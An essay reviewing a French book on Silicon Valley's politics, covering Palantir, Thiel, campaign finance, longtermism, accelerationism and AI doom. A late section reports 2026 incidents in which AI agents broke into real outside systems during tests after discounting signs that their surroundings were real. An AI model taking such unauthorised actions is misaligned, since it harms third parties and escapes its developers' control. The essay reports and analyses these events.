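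France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, shows how slow it can be to replace Palantir. In December 2025 it renewed its contract with the company until 2028. The left-wing deputy Aurélien Saintoul challenged the renewal in a written question to the interior minister, *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*, which quoted Miranda's view that Palantir wants to turn the state into a subsidiary of its digital infrastructure. On 16 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the French company ChapsVision would take over. Intelligence Online's *Palantir contre Lecornu* (2026) reported the same day that Palantir denied its agreement had ended. Atlantico's *Palantir vs le français ChapsVision* (2026) adds that the DGSI had been quietly looking at competitors for six years and that Palantir's contract stays in force during the transition. The six-year search shows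 that the DGSI is dependent on Palantir, but it could still choose a replacement, which a subsidiary could not do.

Customers may also find it easier to leave Palantir. Tariq Krim, a French internet entrepreneur, argues in *Pourquoi les géants de l'IA veulent devenir les nouveaux marchands d'armes* (2026) that generative AI directly threatens Palantir by letting customers build their own analysis tools. Palantir also depends on governments, which provided 54% of its $4.8 billion revenue in 2025. Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose models Palantir builds into its products, threatened Palantir as well.

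### Candidates and campaign money

Tesquet calls Vance a "political fabrication" of Thiel. Vance had worked for Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's funds, before Thiel spent about $15 million supporting his 2022 Senate campaign. But Thiel spent a similar sum that year on another former employee, Blake Masters, who lost in Arizona. Vance was behind in Ohio's Republican primary until Trump endorsed him. Thiel's money gave him the power to make Vance a serious candidate, but Vance needed Trump to become a senator and later vice-president.

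Hadjadji argues more broadly that money buys power in the United States, and that the hundreds of millions of dollars the tech industry gave, crypto companies above all, were decisive in Trump's re-election. For crypto, campaign filings mostly don't support this. Fairshake, the industry's main campaign group, and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, backing candidates of both parties, and stayed out of the presidential race. They spent the most, about $40 million, against Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate banking committee. He lost by fewer than four points, so it is at least plausible that their money was decisive in that race.

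If Hadjadji means tech money in general, she has a better case, because Musk alone spent over $250 million, most of it to elect Trump. But Kamala Harris's campaign raised more than Trump's. In the same conversation, Verdier recalled being impressed by a visit to Michael Bloomberg's headquarters during the 2020 Democratic primaries, where teams of data scientists wrote targeted messages for dozens of small groups of voters. Bloomberg spent around $1 billion of his own money, yet he withdrew the day after Super Tuesday. Musk's spending clearly got him an office in the government, but it is much less clear that money won Trump the election.

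Hadjadji thinks French law limits donors' influence, because nobody in France can give candidates such large sums. Companies may not donate to parties or candidates, and an individual may give candidates no more than €4,600 per election and a party no more than €7,500 a year. Tesquet's example is the billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin, who likes to see himself as a French Thiel and whom Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026) places in a French "techno-reactionary bloc". Tesquet says that because Stérin can't fund a candidate as Thiel funded Vance, he tries to influence elections indirectly, through training, networks and the media. His project for this, Périclès, had a planned budget of €150 million over ten years when L'Humanité published its strategy in 2024. By comparison, a candidate in the second round of the 2022 presidential election could legally spend about €22.5 million.

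The law certainly diverts the money. Tesquet believes it also slows the far right, but this is doubtful, since a decade of training candidates and shaping opinion might do more than one expensive campaign. Verdier considers French rules on political advertising and European data protection further safeguards, and warns that all of them could fail.

### Private jurisdictions

Some of these investors also want to leave the state altogether. In "The Network State" (2022), Balaji Srinivasan proposes that people who share a cause form a community online, fund it with cryptocurrency, buy scattered pieces of land, and then ask existing states to recognise them as a country. Tesquet expects this kind of private sovereignty to compete with states on tax, regulation and security. He says the founders look for places with weak institutions. Verdier recalled from the book that one of these projects selects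 its citizens partly on "aesthetic" grounds. Hadjadji called that a form of racism, but said the real criterion was capital.

Hadjadji connects the same agenda to Trump's foreign policy. She sees the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and a possible annexation of Greenland as chances to take land and resources for data centres, mining and "Freedom Cities", new towns with light regulation. Trump proposed Freedom Cities in 2023, for federal land inside the United States. The link with Greenland has some basis. Dryden Brown, co-founder of Praxis, a start-up that wants to build a city for its online members, said in 2024 that he had gone there to try to buy it. But his trip doesn't show that he influenced the policy, and oil, minerals and military position are reason enough for a president to want these territories.

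Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most advanced of these experiments, and investors close to Thiel helped fund it. A special law allowed it to have its own regulations and courts. Honduras repealed that law in 2022, and its supreme court struck down the whole system in 2024. Próspera's developer responded by claiming nearly $11 billion from Honduras before an international tribunal, a sum that could cripple such a poor country. The claim is a serious threat to Honduran democracy, but it depends on a treaty between states. A private city in an annexed Greenland would rely even more on state power, in the form of the American armed forces, so it would be odd to describe it as competing with the United States.

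### Contracts or convictions

Hadjadji and Tesquet explain the motives behind all this differently. Hadjadji, as her answer to Missika showed, sees ideology as cover for contracts and investments. Tesquet gives more weight to belief, which is why he reads Palantir as a theory and not just as a supplier. He is just as interested in money, but he treats Thiel's investments as evidence of what Thiel believes. He once suggested reading these investors' portfolios as political manifestos, and he warned Verdier and Missika that Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist distract from his investment in uranium enrichment, which could help power AI.

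The big tech companies' accounts show how far Hadjadji exaggerated the role of defence. Meta earned about 98% of its 2024 revenue from advertising. The Pentagon's main cloud contract lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for at most $9 billion in total through 2028. Amazon's revenue grew by $63 billion in 2024, and even if it had received the full $9 billion that year, the contract would have made up only a seventh of that growth. Hadjadji was speaking about the present, though defence may matter more to these companies later, as the military buys more AI.

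Palantir fits her account much better. Its revenue from the US government was $687 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year, although its American corporate business grew faster. In April 2026 Palantir published a manifesto calling for rearmament with AI, which Simpere and Krim both read as partly a sales pitch. Alex Karp, the chief executive, long had a reputation as the Democrat alongside Thiel, but he gave $1 million to a pro-Trump group in 2024 and another $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

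Thiel is harder for Hadjadji to explain. He gave over $1 million to Trump's campaign in 2016, when most people expected Trump to lose, and Palantir didn't need a friendly president, since it has worked for every recent administration. An investor who only wanted contracts would have done better to keep quiet. The pursuit of contracts explains Karp's move to the right fairly well, but Tesquet's emphasis on belief seems closer to the truth for Thiel.

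### The test of 2026

The 2026 midterms, which gave the Democrats Congress, are some evidence against the claim that tech money has captured the American state. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, so voters were hardly passing judgment on technofascism. Trump can still veto any AI law the new Congress passes, and Palantir's contracts remain in force.

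The Federal Trade Commission is a more awkward case for the authors, because it acted before the election and under Trump. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. OpenAI's chief had attended Trump's inauguration, but this evidently did not protect the company from investigation. Tesquet could reasonably answer that neither company belongs to Thiel's circle, and that a captured state would go after that circle's rivals. But he would then have to give up the claim that "tech" as a whole has taken power. An investigation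 that seriously hurt Palantir or Musk's xAI would count against even this narrower version.

Missika predicted that the bosses would adapt, and Palantir's executives were hedging well before the vote. Simpere reported in June that they were giving money to candidates of both parties, as they had for years, although in 2024 more of it had gone to Republicans for the first time. Hedging only works if Democrats accept the money, and nearly a dozen candidates had said they would refuse it or give it to charity.

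The sociologist Olivier Alexandre, interviewed in *Pour la Silicon Valley, Trump est vu comme une opportunité*, attributes the industry's original move to Trump partly to its quarrels with the Democrats under Joe Biden. If he is right, hearings and new regulation in 2027 could push some tech leaders closer to Trump. Maud Quessard, a researcher at the French military's strategic institute, told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that tech companies might not give up their position after a political shift, and might get more involved in politics to keep it.

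## Longtermism, accelerationism and AI doom in her critique

Contracts and campaign money give tech leaders power. Hadjadji and Tesquet think a few of them also claim power over the future, by promising the end of the world or a rescue from it. Hadjadji told Verdier and Missika that the title "Apocalypse Nerds" partly refers to the film *Apocalypse Now* but comes from an article Thiel published in the Financial Times on 10 January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration.

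The Greek word *apokálypsis* means an unveiling. According to Hadjadji, Thiel uses it in this sense because he wants to bring the world the instruments of a revelation, which could lead to an antidemocratic order whose beginnings he already finances. Thiel's claim in his article *A Time for Truth and Reconciliation* is more modest. He expected Trump's return to expose the old regime's secrets about the Kennedy assassination, Jeffrey Epstein and the origins of Covid-19. Hadjadji infers the antidemocratic order from what Thiel funds.

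Tesquet gives the word another meaning. He says an apocalypse is what lies "between time and its end", and that this describes venture capital rather well. Investors back a hundred ideas, knowing that ninety-nine will fail and that one might make them immensely rich and perhaps save humanity. The Greek word doesn't mean that. The phrase is close to one used by the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whom Café-Librairie Michèle Firk lists among the book's references, but Agamben applied it to messianic time, which he contrasted with apocalypse. The comparison with venture capital still works without the etymology, because a fund can lose no more than it invested, and if one of its ideas does wider damage, other people bear most of the harm.

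Tesquet also says that tech leaders hold a near-monopoly on the future. His example is the pay plan, worth up to $1 trillion, that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk. Tesquet admits that Musk may never collect it, but thinks the vote endorsed the idea that one man embodies access to the future. The shareholders may have wanted only to stop Musk from leaving. The way the industry talks about AI is better evidence. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable. If those proponents are right, the public can decide who builds it but can no longer decide whether it gets built.

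### Transhumanism as a refusal of limits

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Hadjadji thinks the tech bosses are revolted that the body fails and dies, and that the Earth will one day end too. They hope to upload their brains, found colonies in space and escape death. When Verdier remarked that this would be for a hundred thousand people, she agreed and called the project profoundly aristocratic. In her view, fortunes this large need a divine justification, so wealth becomes a sign of being chosen by God, as it was under the ancien régime. Tesquet adds a charge of eugenics, connecting Silicon Valley's interest in made-to-order children with Stérin's call for more births "of European stock".

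Hadjadji is probably right that the rich would get such treatments first. But the wish to postpone death is hardly aristocratic, since most people share it and public health services spend a great deal on prolonging life. Some transhumanists also want everyone to benefit. The American sociologist James Hughes argued in 2004 for a "democratic transhumanism", in which governments would guarantee access, and the French association Technoprog holds a similar position. *Transhumanism and AI* also describes a division between transhumanists who expect AI to emancipate humanity and those who see it as an existential threat.

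Her ecological objection is stronger. If everyone lived for three hundred years, the planet would have to support far more people at once, and equal access would make the problem worse. But this objection applies to Hughes as much as to Thiel, so it doesn't show that transhumanism belongs to the far right.

### Longtermism and effective altruism

Hadjadji's own views on longtermism and AI doom are hard to find. Neither she nor Tesquet raised either subject in their long interview with Verdier and Missika. The Montreuil bookshop's announcement of the authors' visit groups longtermists with the technofascists. It puts the philosopher Nick Bostrom and OpenAI's Sam Altman in a "sinister gallery of nerds" with Thiel and Yarvin, and says that neoreactionaries, longtermists and effective accelerationists share a political core. This is the bookshop's summary, and the authors might put it differently.

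Hadjadji came closest to discussing longtermism when she described carbo-fascism as short-termist, a criticism that a longtermist could share. She said its supporters trust technology to solve problems when they arise, and so deny that the problems are already here.

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named effective altruism in 2011 (Crary, 2026, *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*). Much of its money has gone to causes such as malaria nets. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. AlgorithmWatch attributes to them the stronger view that far-future effects should *dominate* decisions, so that lowering the probability of extinction counts for more than building a new hospital.

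Bostrom's arithmetic shows how someone could reach the stronger view. In 2013 he supposed that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives on average. That is a hundred million, far more than any hospital could save. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so whoever estimates it gets to rank everyone else's needs. This is the best reason to include longtermism in a critique of people who claim the future, though Hadjadji has not made this argument in her interviews.

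The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader case against a group of ideologies for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and become posthuman, singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists are a community devoted to better reasoning. Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AI as capable as humans. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) interviews Torres about the pessimism behind these ideologies. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether we can learn anything about Silicon Valley from the label.

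The label does describe a milieu whose members read and fund one another, but it is weaker as a description of their politics. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* treats Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, as the embodiment of effective altruism's turn to longtermism. In France, ICP's *Longtermisme, altruisme efficace et transhumanisme* (2024), which announced a talk on these ideologies by the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, also started from Bankman-Fried's downfall. Bankman-Fried would fit easily into "No Crypto", but he was one of the Democrats' largest donors in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and for years effective altruism's biggest funder, supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Both men may well have had too much influence, but they were not part of an alliance with Trump.

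### Accelerationism on the right and the left

The word "accelerationism" covers people who want opposite things. Nick Land, who named the Dark Enlightenment, sees capitalism as a process that is escaping human control and thinks nobody should try to stop it. He doesn't promise that it will benefit humans, and he thinks politics, especially democracy, only slows it down.

Marc Andreessen adopts Land's vocabulary but draws optimistic conclusions. He has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. In the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he uses Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, but insists that it benefits people. He also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the ideas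 he considers enemies.

Andreessen's manifesto belongs to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) traces it to thermodynamics. Its founders argue that life spreads by capturing and using up energy, and conclude that civilisation ought to use as much as it can. Verdier seems to have had this in mind when he mentioned people who think humanity's purpose is to consume all the energy in the universe. The conclusion suits Andreessen, who invests in AI and nuclear power, but it doesn't follow from the physics, because a law describing how living things behave can't establish how people should behave.

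On the left, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published their "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" in 2013. They argued that capitalism holds technology back, and that the left should use automation to free people from work. Srnicek says in The Blockchain Socialist's *Interview with Nick Srnicek* that he no longer likes the word "accelerationist". The interview also discusses the many people in crypto who adopt the word without knowing what it means. The hosts of Trench Tech described the subject of Hadjadji and Tesquet's book as "the accelerationism of the elites".

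### Whose interests AI doom serves

AI doom is the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics of the tech industry often treat three separate claims as one: that the idea comes from the tech elite, that it serves the elite's power, and that the danger isn't real. Even if the first two are true, the danger could still be real, just as floods are real even though flood insurers profit from talk of them.

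The tech elite paid for much of the early work on AI doom. Thiel funded the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Karpf's *Book review* praises Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* for documenting the mutual support between tech billionaires and thinkers such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and MacAskill. But the worry is older than Silicon Valley's fortunes. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. The worry also has academic defenders today. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist interviewed by Le Grand Continent, called for confining AI well before ChatGPT and now wants nobody to build superintelligence.

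The claim about power is stronger. In France, Prévost (2024) argues in *Les prophètes de l'IA* that AI start-ups pitch investors by claiming that the end of the world is imminent and that a godlike AI could save or annihilate us. A product that could destroy civilisation sounds valuable. Crary argues that longtermism serves the big AI companies, and critics of talk about long-term risk often add that such talk distracts from present harms.

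Andreessen agrees with part of this. In a 2023 essay he argued that AI executives who asked for regulation were using other people's fears to keep out competitors. If doom talk served the whole tech elite, he would have no reason to fight it. Thiel, the most apocalyptic of the book's subjects, has also turned against it. According to recordings obtained by The Washington Post, he said in lectures on the Antichrist in September 2025 that today's Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop science, like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

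Effective altruists and AI safety researchers can therefore reply that they oppose the accelerationists on regulation, the question that matters most to the industry. The Independent said that for some followers, e/acc is simply a campaign against burdensome rules and against the doomers who want sharp curbs on AI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. This is the usual example of the conflict, but a poor one, because the board's exact reasons were unclear and The Independent's source said board members feared they could no longer supervise Altman. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* presents the episode as an apparent fight between rival schools of thought about AI's dangers.

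California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a better test of whether AI doomers serve the industry's interests. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A group that campaigns on AI safety co-sponsored it, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Musk supported the bill, so the two camps were not neatly divided, but it is hard to see how the doomers were helping the industry. Safety researchers also reply that their case doesn't depend on Bostrom's calculations about future lives, because the possibility that AI could kill people alive today is enough reason to act.

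Warnings of AI doom can still help particular companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both justified building powerful AI partly on the grounds that it is coming anyway, so careful people should lead its development. This argument gives a company that fears AI a reason to race to build it, but it depends on powerful AI being inevitable as well as dangerous. Yampolskiy believes in the danger and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, which would end these companies' main business. Hadjadji and Tesquet would do better to challenge the claim that powerful AI is inevitable.

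### What the 2026 incidents change

By the end of 2026, there was evidence about AI's behaviour that didn't depend on anyone's philosophy. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described how OpenAI's AI agents broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, disclosed four cases in which its own models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

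METR evaluates AI models and has roots in the AI safety world, so a critic may fairly ask about its assumptions. But the break-ins happened regardless of who first imagined them, which makes the origin of doom ideas much less important.

They also complicate the claim that doom talk serves power, because whether alarm helps a company depends on how governments respond. A company that reports that its model attacked someone may gain a reputation for honesty or for having a formidable product, but it may also attract investigators, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when the Federal Trade Commission sent them subpoenas.

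The claim that the danger is unreal holds up worst. AI systems have attacked outsiders against their developers' wishes, though breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, so its conclusion is reassuring only while those capabilities stay limited.

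Hadjadji doesn't need to deny any of this. She wants people to focus on what the companies own and build rather than on the metaphysics, and that includes a model that breaks into other people's computers.

### Data centres, ownership and utopia

Her own programme starts with what the technofascists will leave behind: ever larger data centres, unlimited extraction of resources, and private ownership of infrastructure. She wants the left to oppose these much more directly and to give up the belief, which she attributes to some Marxists, that technology can emancipate people under present conditions.

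One of her reasons is that new data centres in the United States raise the price households pay for electricity. This is true in some places. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year from June 2025. New Jersey's regulator announced that household bills would rise by 17% to 20% that June, largely because of the auction.

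However, her claim is wrong as a general rule. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand had grown most. New customers can share the fixed costs of a grid, but they raise costs for everyone else when supply is short or new power lines are needed, which is increasingly the case. Regulators also decide who pays. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they had requested, even if they used less. This supports Hadjadji's political argument more than her economic one, because it means that opposition can change electricity bills.

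Verdier objected that people should focus on who owns the technology, because the technology itself isn't the problem. AI, Verdier argued, could have come from public research, with open models and public infrastructure. Hadjadji answered that a handful of companies produce most AI. She wouldn't stop researchers at the CNRS, France's national research centre, or people trying to build local AI, but she wants open opposition to what she calls a system of organised predation.

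This answer concedes more than she seems to notice, because if the problem is that a few companies have captured AI, Verdier is right about the owners. She could have said that a public data centre uses as much electricity as a private one of the same size and efficiency. The break-ins raise a similar problem for Verdier, because a publicly owned model could attack outsiders too, and if its developers released it openly, anyone could remove its safeguards. Public ownership would make it easier for citizens to demand a smaller data centre or a safer model, but would not guarantee either.

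Hadjadji also aims to reclaim the making of utopias from the technofascists, whose Promethean visions, she says, have bewitched everyone. Boucher and McAvan (2026) give an example in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Altman all say they enjoy Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which imagine a society of abundance with no money and no bosses, but they have kept only the spaceships and the intelligent machines.

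When Verdier asked, laughing, whether the left needed its own accelerationism, Hadjadji said she had read the left accelerationists with great scepticism but agreed that the left had lost its ability to create utopias. Missika thought the left had run out of programme because it had built the welfare state it dreamed of in the nineteenth century and now spent nearly all its time defending it. Hadjadji replied that the task was to define post-capitalism and a concrete way of getting there, and that a few people had started. Verdier had already complained that only the last two pages of "Apocalypse Nerds" contain a call to action, and that local solidarity and empathy seemed small beside the geopolitical challenge. The left accelerationists Srnicek and Williams proposed a shorter working week and a basic income. Hadjadji has good reasons to distrust their faith in automation, but she offered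 Verdier and Missika no demands as definite as those.
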